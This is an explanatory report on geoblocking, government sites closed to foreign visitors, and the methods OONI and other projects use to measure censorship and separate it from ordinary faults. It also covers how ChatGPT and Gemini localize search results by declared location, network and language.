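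Cloudflare, which employed two of the researchers, supplied a list of every country rule that its customers had active in July 2018. The list roughly confirmed the measurements and also covered North Korea, where Luminati had no computers. Among Cloudflare's enterprise customers, 16.5% blocked North Korea, more than blocked any other country. Sanctions are the likely reason, because North Korea sends so little traffic that fraud can hardly explain the blocking. Customers with free accounts, who had the blocking feature for a few months because of a software error, blocked China and Russia about twice as often as Iran. They were probably more worried about spam and break-ins than about sanctions law.

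These counts are a minimum because they leave out timeouts, most refusal pages that sites wrote themselves, and the ambiguous pages served by the CDNs Akamai and Incapsula.

### Russia and Cuba in later studies

In May 2022, less than three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Ramesh and colleagues tested 8,763 popular sites from four places in Russia and 15 other countries. They found 444 foreign sites that refused Russian visitors: 68 by ignoring DNS lookups, 90 by refusing the connection and 286 by showing a refusal page. The count was 10 in 2018, and it rose partly because the later study included more kinds of refusal. But 159 of the sites refused only Russia among the countries tested, and more began doing so during the measurements.

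The sites with refusal pages included 42 news outlets, mostly American, one of which was the public broadcaster PBS. Russia was blocking the BBC at the same time. A local agent in Moscow that looked for foreign reporting on the war could not have reached the BBC because of censorship, or PBS because of geoblocking.

*Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2024) tested 10,093 sites from one home connection in Cuba and found that 546 refused it. Of these, 88% gave no useful explanation. Thirty-two refusal pages arrived with HTTP status 200, the code for success, so a fetcher that relies on status codes would mistake them for the requested content. Spotify explained its refusal, but only on a page that the researchers reached by following a redirect, so a fetcher that ignores redirects would miss the explanation.

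### Why companies refuse countries

American sanctions don't generally require a website to block visitors from Cuba. Ablove and colleagues point to a general license, first issued in 2010, that covers the exchange of communications over the internet, and to further exemptions for some software and online courses. But a company has to work out whether its service qualifies, and a mistake can bring a fine of up to a million dollars, so blocking the whole country is cheaper. *How Geoblocking Limits Digital Access in Sanctioned States* (Oppenheimer, Ablove and Ensafi, 2024) therefore describes much of this blocking as voluntary. Ramesh and colleagues also note that some services kept blocking visitors from Sudan after the United States relaxed its sanctions in 2017.

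Export rules can also make a primary source unavailable. In June 2026, as SpaceX prepared the largest share sale in history, a Reuters review published by Malay Mail (2026) found that people in mainland China and Hong Kong couldn't open the company's website or its documents for investors. An IT expert told Reuters that the company had probably blocked access itself. Shi and Zhou (2026) report in the state-owned China Daily that the sale excluded investors from both places and that SpaceX cited American arms-export rules. An AI agent browsing from Hong Kong would have had to rely on secondhand accounts of the documents.

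Privacy law has had a similar effect in Europe. When the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, several large American news sites blocked European visitors instead of adapting to it. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) cites an estimate that 13.7% of American media outlets still block them. This matters most for local news. If the fire at the chemical plant happened in a small American town, an agent in Berlin might be unable to open the only newspaper that sent a reporter.

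Licensing restricts where films and sports can be shown, because a broadcaster often buys the rights for one country only. The European Union has banned some forms of geoblocking but exempted streaming services such as Netflix. Some shops refuse foreign visitors because they don't ship abroad, and others because they charge different prices in different countries. In the larger sample from McDonald and colleagues, 14% of shopping sites refused at least one country. Gambling sites follow national licensing rules, and the measurement study *ICLab* (2019) found three that cited local regulations when returning a 403 error.

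Fraud prevention is the hardest motive to verify, because sites seldom publish their reasons. Nigeria, which was not under comparable sanctions, had as many refusals as China among the popular sites in 2018. *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (Afroz et al., 2018) identified 13 sites that refused visitors from Africa. The paper classes refusals over fraud and abuse as censorship only if a government ordered them.

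### Governments that close their own sites to foreigners

When an agent is researching another country, the most damaging refusals come from that country's government websites, because the original law, court ruling or statistic may not be available anywhere else. In November 2025, Brussee tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites from Shanghai and 13 places outside mainland China, using home connections so that the requests wouldn't look like data-center traffic. About 91% of the sites opened from Shanghai, about 65% from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and fewer than half from each of the other places.

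Most of the failures don't look deliberate. Timeouts affected 38% to 40% of the sites and clustered in regions far from China's main international gateways, not in politically sensitive regions such as Xinjiang and Tibet. Brussee traced one request from the Netherlands to a site in Shaanxi. It reached China quickly, moved between Guangdong, Beijing and Shanxi, and never arrived. Central government inspectors mark down government sites that load slowly but don't test them from abroad, so local officials have little reason to fix foreign access.

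About 1,125 of the sites (8.3%) used explicit geoblocking when Brussee tested them from the United States. Roughly two-thirds of those returned a 403 error, and the rest didn't resolve through DNS servers outside China. A few sites used less obvious methods. All the websites of Shaoyang, a city in Hunan, gave foreign visitors error 502, which normally means that one server got a bad response from another. Brussee sent a request directly to the CDN's servers in China and got the same error, apparently from a security filter, while visitors inside the country got the page.

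The Chinese province of Anhui, which has more than 60 million people, has consistently refused foreign visitors to its websites since October 2022. China's Supreme People's Court has blocked them from its Chinese-language site since September 2023. Jiangxi blocked foreign visitors from its provincial sites in early 2025 but had reopened them by November. *China's 'Reverse Firewall'* (Li, 2026), an article in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government, reports that the websites of the Central Party School and three ministries became unreachable from many foreign locations in June 2026.

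Brussee calls these practices a "reverse great firewall" and links them to official fears that foreigners could piece together secrets from harmless-looking public data. China's cabinet warned of this risk in 2022, shortly before Anhui's block became permanent. Brussee acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial, since no public Chinese policy mentions geoblocking. A site in Zhejiang showed foreign visitors a message saying their address had been blocked over a suspected attack, even when that address had never contacted the site before.

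Commercial Chinese databases have shut out foreign users in other ways. In 2022 and 2023, foreign users lost access to the academic database CNKI, the company register Qichacha and the financial service Wind. Platforms like these used methods such as canceling licenses and requiring registration with a Chinese phone number, so a Chinese IP address alone may not get an agent in. China's government is not the only one to block foreign visitors. Brussee cites tests from 2020 in which American government and military sites refused visitors from mainland China and Hong Kong.

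Russia closed its sites faster. Of 542 government domains that worked inside Russia in 2022, Ramesh and colleagues found 136 that were closed to every other country they tested and 112 more that opened only in Russia and Kazakhstan. Most timed out. Records from Censys, a project that scans the whole internet, show that 99 of them stopped responding within four weeks of the invasion of Ukraine. Self-defense is a plausible motive, since Russian officials had reported heavy cyberattacks and one site's refusal page came from a company that defends against them. The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, also stopped getting copies of 122 of the 163 government domains it had been saving regularly, so agents lost their usual fallback for those sites.

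Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that Russian government sites could still be opened only from inside the country. A VPN with a Russian address has become a less reliable way to reach them. Tubridy (2026), in *Russian Websites Begin Blocking VPN Users as Internet Controls Tighten*, confirmed that the online shop Ozon and the streaming service Kinopoisk had begun blocking VPN users in April 2026, around a deadline that the digital ministry had reportedly set for more than 20 platforms. The state services portal Gosuslugi did the same that week, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia's VPN crackdown disrupts banks, marketplaces and government services*. If the ministry required these refusals, they are censorship, even though the websites carry them out.

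### Country, data center or bot?

A site may return 403 to an agent's fetcher because of the fetcher's country, because it uses a data-center address or because it is a program. When McDonald and colleagues requested 6,282 sites from a rented server in Iran, 707 returned 403, compared with 69 from the United States. But when they opened the refused pages in a real browser through the same servers, about 30% of Akamai's refusals disappeared. The address hadn't changed, so those sites had been refusing the program. Nearly the same sites refused it in every country.

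Akamai used the same page for both kinds of refusal, so the text couldn't show which one had occurred. Giving the program a browser's name wasn't enough to make it pass as one, because a real browser also sends other details with each request and opens its encrypted connections in a recognizable way. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), from a company that sells web-scraping tools, describes a test for whether a site filters by this connection signature. The test sends the site two requests, one with the signature of a common programming library and one that imitates a browser's. If only the first fails, the site is filtering by signature.

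The same principle separates all three causes: change one thing and keep the rest the same.

| Suspected cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Country | A home connection in another country | Browser and type of connection |
| Data-center address | A home connection instead of a data center | Browser and country |
| Declared or detected identity | An ordinary browser instead of the fetcher | The IP address |

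Comparing a fetcher in a Virginia data center with a user's browser at home in Warsaw changes the country, the type of network and the client software all at once. If the page opens only in Warsaw, the comparison shows that the two requests were treated differently, but not why. Rules can also combine these factors. For example, a site might accept requests from American data centers and Brazilian homes but refuse those from Brazilian data centers. Only testing both kinds of connection in both countries would reveal this.

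Each request also needs repeating. *403 Forbidden* found that, for just under half of its site-country pairs, even a site that openly geoblocked didn't always return its refusal page. A South African retailer refused visitors from 33 countries in the first round of tests and from none of them a few days later.

The control measurement can also fail. OONI, a project whose volunteers test websites for censorship, often sent its control requests through Tor, an anonymity network that many sites refuse. McDonald and colleagues checked OONI's records for sites on Akamai and Cloudflare. They found 36,028 measurements in which the control request received a 403, and only 14,380 in which the volunteer was refused but the control succeeded.

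## How researchers measure blocking and tell it from ordinary faults

A failed request is better evidence of blocking when the same request succeeds from another network at about the same time. The largest public collection of such comparisons comes from the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), whose volunteers run a free program on their phones and computers. Since 2012 they have contributed more than a billion measurements from 25,000 networks.

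### The same page from two networks

Web Connectivity, OONI's test for websites, requests the same web address twice, once from the volunteer's network and once from a test helper, a server on a network that OONI believes to be free of censorship. The test helper's request is the control measurement. Both requests go through the usual steps in order, from the DNS lookup to the page request. On the volunteer's side, the program also identifies the resolver, so that researchers know which DNS server answered the lookup.

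The program then compares the two sets of results and labels the kind of mismatch it finds.

| Label | What happened on the volunteer's network | What it may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| dns | The lookup failed unexpectedly or returned different addresses | False DNS answer |
| tcp_ip | No connection to any of the site's addresses, though the test helper connected | Address blocking |
| http-failure | The request failed, though the test helper's succeeded | Forged reset or dropped packets |
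| http-diff | A page arrived, but it differed from the test helper's | Block page |

The labels are coarse and can omit evidence of blocking. In February 2023, for example, a volunteer in Pakistan tested dw.com, the site of the German broadcaster DW. The lookup returned the right address and the TCP connection opened, but a reset arrived right after the volunteer's device sent the message containing the SNI, which suggests a filter that reads site names. The label was only "http-failure", so a researcher had to open the detailed record to see when the reset arrived.

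The program reports http-diff if the two pages' status codes differ. If the codes match, the pages must differ in all three of length, title and the names of their HTTP headers (technical lines sent with the page). *Make the blocking detection heuristics more strict* (Filastò, 2016) lowered the length cutoff from 80% to about 70%, so two pages counted as different in length only if the shorter was less than about 70% as long as the longer.

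These rules can detect a block page but not a small edit, such as a changed death toll, because the length, headers, title and status code could all still match. OONI would then record the page as accessible.

OONI's *webconnectivitylte* (2025) documents a newer version of the test, which queries several resolvers and tries every address they return. It also tries addresses that only the test helper found. If the volunteer's device can open the site at one of those, the false DNS answer was probably the only obstacle. The new version can record several kinds of blocking at once, which is useful in countries such as China that filter both DNS lookups and SNIs.

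### Anomalies and confirmed blocking

OONI calls a mismatch an anomaly. It calls blocking "confirmed" only when the result contains a known fingerprint, which is either the text of a block page or a DNS answer with an address that censors are known to use. For example, in March 2023 an Iranian provider answered a lookup for instagram.com with 10.10.34.35, a private address that hosts Iran's block page. An overloaded server or a bad Wi-Fi connection wouldn't produce that answer. People review each fingerprint before OONI adds it to the database.

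OONI doesn't count resets and timeouts as confirmed blocking, because ordinary faults cause them too. Most of the blocking in its data therefore appears only as anomalies, and a count of confirmed cases makes a country that resets connections look freer than one that shows block pages. This bias is probably growing, since block pages that name the filter's maker have become much rarer.

Even a confirmed result can attribute blocking to the wrong country. One OONI measurement from Australia lists the BBC as confirmed blocked because the volunteer was using a Russian resolver, which returned the address of a Russian block page. A confirmed result can also reflect an outdated block. In a 2023 test in India, a provider returned its block page for paktimes.com although the site had closed and its domain name was for sale.

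OONI began at the Tor Project, which runs the Tor anonymity network. The Tor Project's *Methodology*, an early statement of OONI's approach, favors false positives over false negatives because researchers can investigate the false positives later. That makes sense for an archive, but it means a single anomaly that no one has investigated does not prove censorship.

### What else produces an anomaly

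CDNs cause many false alarms. They send visitors to nearby servers, so a lookup in Nairobi and one in Amsterdam can return different addresses that are both correct. OONI's *Ontology*, which sets out its current analysis rules, gives a DNS answer that matches nothing in the control a "blocked" score of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. OONI considers this rule the most likely source of false positives. Checking certificates can reduce these errors, because an address is very likely genuine if any volunteer has completed an encrypted connection to it and received a valid certificate for the site.

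Geoblocking and regional versions of a page can both trigger http-diff. If a website returns 403 in Sudan and 200 to the test helper, the responses differ even though no Sudanese network interfered. An internet provider can forge a 403 on an unencrypted page, but a 403 that arrives over an encrypted connection with a valid certificate almost certainly came from the website or its CDN.

The control identifies most broken sites, because they usually fail for the test helper too. It can't detect a weak connection on the volunteer's side, so researchers check other tests of the same site on the same network. If one test fails and the rest succeed, OONI advises treating the failure as a likely false positive.

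Sometimes the fault is in the measuring program. The messaging app Signal replaced the root certificate that its apps trust, and older versions of OONI's program, which had only the old one, began to report valid certificates as invalid. OONI's rules treat such errors as strong evidence of blocking. The control didn't reveal the mistake because the test helper worked correctly. To find such defects, OONI recommends checking what the failures have in common. The program is at fault if they occur on many unrelated networks but only with old versions, while the network is the likelier cause if they occur with every version but only on that network.

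The recorded location can also be wrong. The program sends a message called a check-in when it starts a test, and OONI's *From Heuristics to Anonymous Credentials* reports on 16,139 check-ins from three days in March 2025. In 7.41% of them, the reported country or network didn't match the address the message came from, mostly because of VPNs. In 49 cases, the reported country was Canada but the address was Russian. OONI also found an unfamiliar program submitting tests supposedly from China at an unrealistically fast rate of about 200 a minute.

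OONI used to label each result either "normal" or "anomaly". Its current analysis gives separate scores for blocked, down (unavailable for some other reason) and working. OONI says that "readers keep labels and discard qualifiers," so when there are too few tests, it plans to show "not enough data" instead of "blocked" with a low confidence score.

### Where the tests run

A volunteer's device is the most realistic vantage point, because it gets what other customers of the same internet provider get. But coverage depends on who runs the program, on which network and when. OONI receives more tests when new censorship starts, probably because people get curious, so there may be few earlier results for comparison.

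Censored Planet measures blocking without volunteers. *The WorldWideBlock Toolkit*, by Riedler, Ververis and Bajpai, describes Censored Planet's two tools, Satellite and Hyperquack. Satellite sends DNS lookups to resolvers around the world that are open to anyone and compares their answers with those of trusted resolvers. Hyperquack sends requests to ordinary web servers in the country under study, but names the site being tested in each request. The server doesn't host that site, so it should respond much as it does to the name of any other site it doesn't host. If the response changes or the connection breaks only for the tested name, a filter along the route may be reacting to that name.

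Most of these requests enter the country from outside, so they can miss blocking that applies only to outgoing requests, such as China's blocking of google.com. Some of the servers support Echo, an old protocol that returns whatever it receives. When a request goes to one of these, the domain name crosses the filter in both directions.

Remote DNS tests can also wrongly report sites that use CDNs as blocked. Voidly, which combines public measurements and builds a VPN, compared 384 cases in which Censored Planet had reported a block and OONI had tested the same site. According to Voidly's *Incident records in the source response*, OONI confirmed the block in 110 cases and reached the site in the other 274. For instance, Censored Planet had reported Facebook as blocked in Singapore, which doesn't block it. All the sites belonged to large platforms that use CDNs, so the two projects may agree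 more often on small sites.

The ICLab project rented its vantage points, mostly commercial VPN servers, which let its researchers control the tests and repeat them on a schedule. But VPN servers are usually in data centers, where filtering can be lighter than on home or mobile connections, and VPN companies sometimes misstate their servers' locations.

GFWatch avoids most of these difficulties by testing only for forged DNS answers from China's firewall. It sends its lookups to machines that can't answer them, so any reply must be forged.

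| Instrument | What it can see | What it misses | Coverage | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OONI | What a real connection gets at each step | Throttling, and any site or network that nobody tests | More than 27,000 domains, unevenly by country and date | The volunteer |
| Censored Planet | False DNS answers, and filters that react to a site's name | Some filters that act only on outgoing traffic | About 2,000 domains a week in many countries | Whoever runs the server or resolver |
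| ICLab | False DNS answers, forged packets and block pages | Filtering found only on home or mobile connections | About 54 million page tests in 2017 and 2018 | The VPN company |
| GFWatch | False DNS answers from China's national firewall | Every other technique and country | 534 million domains in nine months of 2020 | No user in China |

Combining volunteer and remote measurements can remove some errors. Riedler and colleagues checked more than 20 million OONI anomalies with over 500 million remote measurements. If a volunteer's request for a site failed, they sent the same site name to a server on the same provider's network. A second failure makes it much more likely that the provider is blocking the site, because the volunteer's own firewall or parental filter can't affect the remote test. The method can still go wrong if the volunteer's network and the remote server both have security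 software that blocks the same site. The researchers found by manual checking that an anomaly for chatgpt.com on a Deutsche Telekom network was a false positive.

### The risk to people in the country

A measurement may leave a record that somebody's connection requested a banned site. People who use OONI have at least chosen to run the program. The Tor Project promised to explain what traffic each test creates and what data it collects, so that people can judge their own risk. It pointed out that testing over open Wi-Fi differs from testing on a phone whose SIM card is registered to the owner's passport. A local agent that keeps retrying a banned page creates the same kind of record, and its user may not know.

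Encore, a measurement system that researchers began testing in early 2014, used website visitors' browsers to check for blocking without giving them a choice. Website owners added a small piece of code to their pages that made each visitor's browser try, invisibly, to load something from a possibly blocked site and report whether it had worked. Bit by Bit's *Encore* points out that the target could be the website of a banned political party. Hidden requests to other sites are common on the web, but they are usually for purposes such as advertising and rarely test for censorship.

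Between May 2014 and January 2015, Encore collected 141,626 measurements from 88,260 addresses in 170 countries, far more people than a project of that size could have recruited. Georgia Tech's ethics board declined to review the project, and Princeton's decided that it wasn't research on human subjects. In *No Encore for Encore?*, Narayanan and Zevenbergen also concluded that Encore didn't yet meet the standard definition of such research, and they saw significant benefits in the project. That definition doesn't determine whether a visitor in Iran could get into trouble.

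The researchers had started with more than 300 addresses. By May 2014 they had cut the tests to small icons from a few sites, and their published results cover only Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. Browsers already contacted these three sites routinely through buttons and videos on other pages. Narrowing the tests made them much safer, but it meant Encore mostly detected blocking that was already well known, such as China's blocking of all three sites.

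### How many failures are enough

Encore's data was noisy, because a picture can fail to load for many reasons. In India, where connections were unreliable, about 5% of the image tests failed for sites that nobody was blocking. The researchers therefore used a statistical test. They assumed that, without blocking, each attempt has at least a 70% chance of success. If *n* attempts from a country produce *x* successes, the test calculates how likely so few successes would be:

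P(X ≤ x), where X ~ Binomial(n, 0.7)

If this probability is 5% or less, the site fails the test in that country. Encore reports blocking only if the site passes in other countries, which rules out a site that is down everywhere.

Two failures in two attempts aren't enough, since the probability is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Three in three are, at 2.7%. With more attempts, the share that has to fail gets smaller:

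| Attempts | Failures needed | Chance of at least that many without blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 4 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 6 | 4.7% |
| 20 | 10 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 39 | 3.4% |

The 70% assumption is deliberately cautious. If attempts actually succeed 95% of the time, three attempts in a row will all fail by chance about once in 8,000 tries. But the assumption also makes the test miss partial blocking. Suppose providers that serve a quarter of a country's users block a site completely and everyone else can open it. About 75% of attempts will succeed, and the test will almost never report a block, however many attempts it has. Running the test separately for each provider would solve this, if there were enough data.

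The calculation also assumes independent attempts, but three failures on one laptop with bad Wi-Fi are closer to one observation than to three. OONI therefore wants to count separate devices and, for DNS results, separate resolvers too, because devices that share a resolver get the same stored answers.

Whether connections fail in the same way each time also helps distinguish blocking from ordinary faults. Fifty resets on one network suggest a configured filter, while 25 resets and 25 timeouts could come from unstable equipment or from two different filters. But real blocking can also look erratic, as China's QUIC filter does when traffic is heavy.

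### Low anomaly rates for AI services in Russia

Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) shows how hard low failure rates are to interpret. It uses OONI measurements from April 12 to 25, 2026, for five addresses belonging to ChatGPT, OpenAI, Claude and Gemini. In Russia, the anomaly rate for each address was between 3.8% and 8.1%. Voidly concluded that Russia "interferes with all five" and, because the rates were similar, suggested that internet providers were filtering the services generally.

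The failure rates are too low to support this conclusion. More than nine in ten tests found nothing wrong, and the failure rates are far below the 30% that Encore's method would have allowed for. A much more sensitive analysis could in principle detect a small increase in failures, but it would require the number of tests and the rate at which the same sites fail where nobody blocks them.

Voidly's report doesn't give the number of tests. The sample sizes it lists seem to count only the records that showed a problem. They add up to 231 across all countries, almost the same as the 233 records that Voidly classed as blocking or interference. The report also lists a sample size of 10 to 14 for each Russian rate, but one failure in 11 tests would be 9.1%, not the 3.8% it shows for openai.com.

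The number of tests matters a great deal. If 5% of tests of these sites normally fail, 100 tests would produce eight or more failures by chance about 13% of the time, so an 8% failure rate would be weak evidence of blocking. If 81 of 1,000 tests failed, chance would be a very poor explanation, though the cause could still be something other than blocking.

Voidly doesn't give a normal failure rate for comparison either. It labeled any anomaly rate above zero and below 50% "interference", and all five addresses also got that label in the United States, Britain, Germany, Canada and Spain. Under this rule, whether a country gets the label depends mainly on how many tests it has. At a normal failure rate of 5%, a country with 14 tests has about an even chance of at least one anomaly, and a country with 100 tests is almost certain to have one.

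Voidly's *Why a single threshold can't clean censorship false-positives* (2026) describes how the company later had the same difficulty with its map of national blocking. The map listed Facebook as blocked in the Netherlands because OONI had marked 21 of 5,755 Dutch tests, on three networks, as confirmed blocks. Voidly tried requiring at least 10% of a network's tests to be confirmed, which removed the Dutch errors but also removed nearly all of China's blocks and all 218 of Italy's, which are real and mostly aimed at piracy. It then tried requiring 30% of tests to be anomalies or confirmed blocks, which raised China's count from 15 to 763 but also raised Germany's from 6 to 230.

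Voidly has since put that blocklist under review, so these numbers aren't reliable counts of blocked sites. But they show why a single cutoff for every site fails. Large platforms produce anomalies everywhere because of CDNs and bot defenses. Voidly proposed comparing each site's anomaly rate in a country with its worldwide rate, but hadn't built this. For Facebook, China's rate was three to four times the worldwide median, while the Dutch rate wasn't elevated.

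If the Russian rates turned out higher than the worldwide ones, the next step would be to separate them by provider. A national rate of 6% could mean that every ChatGPT test fails on one small provider, or that a few tests fail on every network. The first pattern would be good evidence that the provider blocks ChatGPT, especially if the failures were all of one kind, such as resets after the SNI. Voidly lists no blocking method for any of the 233 records, so readers would need OONI's original data to check the kind of failure. Blocking by one provider still wouldn't prove that the state had ordered it.

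Researchers also need to rule out refusals by the AI companies themselves. Voidly's *AI is blocked two ways* (2026), published two months after the April report, attributes the lack of access in Russia to companies that decline to serve the country and describes the network path as open. Voidly has put some of the data behind that article under review too. The April report assumes that such refusals don't show up in network measurements, but under OONI's rules they can. If a site returned 403 to a Russian volunteer and 200 to the test helper, the result would be http-diff. If it refused both, the results would match and the site could count as accessible.

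The April report has much stronger evidence of blocking in China. Over the same two weeks, every test of chatgpt.com failed and every test of claude.ai succeeded. Poor connections or faulty devices would probably have affected both. Researchers had also detected the firewall blocking chat.openai.com in 2023. But Voidly's finding that Claude was "reachable from China" applies only to the network connection. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there, so a person in Shanghai might connect to the site and still be unable to sign up.

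## How search results change with place, language and search engine

Even without blocking, an agent's search results depend on the user's apparent location, the language of the query and the search engine. Much of this variation is useful, since someone in Boise searching for a plumber wants one nearby. But it also means that two agents can answer from different evidence without either getting an error message.

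### How place enters a search

One way a user's location can affect an agent's search is that the model writes the place into its query. In *Location, Location, Generation*, Chen and Koudas (2026) asked ChatGPT for "credit unions in my area" and gave the user's location as Boise, Idaho. ChatGPT searched for "credit unions Boise Idaho area branches near Boise Idaho".

The search service can also localize results when the query names no place. When a user in Boise asked when to plant tomatoes, ChatGPT cited Oregon State University, in the neighboring state, although its queries hadn't mentioned a location. Someone reading an agent's log of its own queries will see only the localization that the agent wrote into them.

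Ordinary search engines have long differed in how they determine a visitor's location. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017) found that Google and Bing changed their results with the visitor's IP address. For example, a Google search for the furniture store "pier one" gave different results in Massachusetts and California. Later audits found that Google Search used coordinates supplied by the browser over the IP address, and *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024) relied on this to study election searches around the United States. *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024) ran automated browsers in South Africa, France and California, all with the same Paris coordinates, and found that results on YouTube, which Google owns, still followed the IP address.

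AI search tools also accept a declared location. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation describes the same settings as Anthropic's, and Google's Gemini documentation describes a setting for latitude and longitude. To find out what these settings do, a researcher has to change the declared location and the network location separately.

### The localization index

Chen and Koudas used 300 English questions on ten commercial topics, including health care, insurance, cars and public services. None of the questions named a place. A hundred were requests for something nearby ("best plumber near me"), a hundred had answers that depend on the place ("how much is sales tax on a car"), and a hundred had nothing to do with place ("best robot vacuum").

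In the first experiment, the researchers sent the questions to ChatGPT from one network but declared 19 different locations: 15 American cities plus London, Toronto, Sydney and Dublin. They also sent the questions with no declared location. They made every request twice, once as typed and once with an instruction to search the web, and then repeated the whole set, which gave 24,000 answers.

In the second experiment, the researchers declared no location and sent the questions to ChatGPT and Gemini from five network locations: their own connection in Canada and VPN servers in New York, Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They again made each request twice, and they repeated the Canadian session three days later to see how much the results changed over those days. The experiment added 7,200 answers, for a total of 31,200.

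Repeating each query matters because AI search results are unstable. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues ran the same queries two months apart for *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (2025). Only 18% of the pages behind Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries above its search results) were the same both times, compared with 45% of ordinary Google results. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of generative search on Reddit, found that sources varied more between identical queries about small communities than about large ones. If a researcher runs a query once from Boise and once from Miami, some of the difference in results will be unrelated to location.

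Chen and Koudas compared the websites cited in two answers with the Jaccard index. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of websites, it is the number they share divided by the number of different websites in both sets together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

An index of 1 means identical sources, and 0 means no website in common. The localization index then subtracts the overlap between places from the overlap between identical requests:

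localization index = mean J(same place, asked twice) − mean J(different places)

Suppose an agent asks about sales tax on a car twice from each of two cities and gets these invented results:

| Request | Websites cited |
|---|---|
| Boise, first | Idaho tax office, car guide, bank |
| Boise, second | Idaho tax office, car guide, newspaper |
| Miami, first | Florida tax office, car guide, insurer |
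| Miami, second | Florida tax office, car guide, dealer |

The two Boise answers share two of four websites, an overlap of 0.5, and the two Miami answers have the same overlap. The first Boise and first Miami answers share only the car guide out of five websites, an overlap of 0.2, and the second Boise and second Miami answers also have an overlap of 0.2. The localization index is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. An index of zero would mean that moving the user changed the sources no more than asking again did.

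The index can't exceed the overlap between identical requests, so it isn't the percentage of sources that changed. If two identical requests share only 40% of their websites, the index will be at most 0.4 even when two cities have no sources in common.

### ChatGPT and Gemini used different locations

| What changed | Nearby | Depends on place | Unrelated to place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: declared city, within the US | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
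| ChatGPT: declared city, different countries | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT: network, different countries | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemini: network, different countries | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

ChatGPT used the declared location rather than the network location, while Gemini did the reverse. Gemini accepts declared coordinates, but they had no effect in a pilot test by Chen and Koudas. Google's documentation says that coordinates can customize the results, but it describes Google's business platform, which may not behave like the version Chen and Koudas tested.

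ChatGPT treated each city as a separate location, while Gemini used only the country. ChatGPT's sources for nearby services differed about as much between cities less than 1,000 kilometers apart as between cities more than 3,000 kilometers apart. Gemini's index between New York and Los Angeles was 0.00.

The 0.23 for Gemini is the most important figure for a general research agent, because a user who asks for the best robot vacuum has no reason to expect national sources. Gemini wrote a country into its queries for only 4% of the answers in this group, so the search service probably did most of the localizing. Drift over time doesn't explain the 0.23, since the two Canadian sessions differed by only 0.05. If agents in London and Sydney get different sources from Gemini for such a question, ordinary localization is a likely explanation, and it would be a mistake to infer blocking.

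ChatGPT used both routes. With a declared location, the model wrote the place into all of its searches for nearby services and 48% of its searches for questions whose answers depend on the place. The index of difference between two answers' sources was still 0.17 when neither answer's queries named a location, and 0.37 when both did.

The recommendations changed along with the sources. Of the businesses that ChatGPT recommended for nearby questions, 96% appeared in only one of the 15 American cities. The index between American cities also varied by subject. Among questions that depend on the place, it was 0.57 for public services, where each state has its own government site, and 0.02 for telecom and utilities, where ChatGPT cited national sources. Each of these two figures is based on ten questions.

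Chen and Koudas tested commercial questions in English, so their numbers may not hold for news or politics. They used small models, gpt-5.4-mini and gemini-3.1-flash-lite, through their APIs. They found slightly more localization when they checked 60 questions with the full-size gpt-5.4, but they did no such check for Gemini. Their VPN servers were in data centers, and Gemini might localize more finely for home connections.

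Kirsten and colleagues sent 4,706 English queries from virtual machines in the United States and Germany and found only minor differences between the two countries. But they compared overall properties, such as how varied the sources were and how many topics the answers covered, which can stay the same even if location changes the websites each query brings up. The clearest difference was that Google produced an AI Overview for 81% of the queries from the United States and 65% of those from Germany.

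### Default locations

Many applications never declare a location, so the service has to assume one. When no location was declared, ChatGPT responded to 63% of questions about nearby places by asking for a city or ZIP code. When it did search, its sources overlapped more with its sources for American cities (0.25) than with those for cities elsewhere (0.10).

A likely reason appears in *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. A developer there reports that including the web search tool without a location added "The user is in an estimated location of United States." to the model's instructions. Someone replied that this was expected behavior and advised applications to set the location themselves. The developer also found that declaring an approximate location with no country or city removes the sentence.

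This default may also explain why the network made no difference to ChatGPT. If OpenAI's tool gives the model a United States location for every user who hasn't declared one, a request from Sydney will look the same as one from New York.

By default, Gemini localizes its searches to the country that the request comes from, which for an application is usually the country of its server. If a company in Nairobi runs its agent on a server in Frankfurt, Gemini will probably search as though the users were in Germany.

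### The ChatGPT website and the language of the question

ChatGPT's answers did not depend on the connection's location when tested through the developer interface, but they did on the public website. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, asked the logged-out website to recommend software in six languages, over connections in Berlin, Oslo, Istanbul and Tallinn. When asked in Turkish for accounting software over the Istanbul connection, ChatGPT named Turkish products. Over the Berlin connection, it answered the same question in Turkish but named mostly German products.

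The two studies are compatible. A visitor's browser connects to the website from the visitor's network, so OpenAI can infer a location and pass it to the model. But an API request comes from an application's server, which may be far from the user.

Language had an effect of its own. From one home connection in Tallinn, Żatuchin asked for freelancers' accounting software six times in each of three languages:

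| Language of the question | Answers naming an Estonian product | Answers naming a global product |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Russian | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| English | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

In two of its English answers, ChatGPT noted that the user was in Estonia and that local tax rules favored a local product, but recommended only foreign ones. Having the user's location therefore wasn't enough to make ChatGPT recommend a local product.

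The effect didn't appear for project management software. ChatGPT named no domestic product in any language, even in Germany, which has several. Żatuchin suspects that national regulation explains the difference, because accounting software has to follow each country's tax rules. The evidence is thin, since the study covered two kinds of software with six runs per combination. Żatuchin's company also sells this type of measurement. The answers had no citations, so the study can't separate the effect of the search results from that of the model's training.

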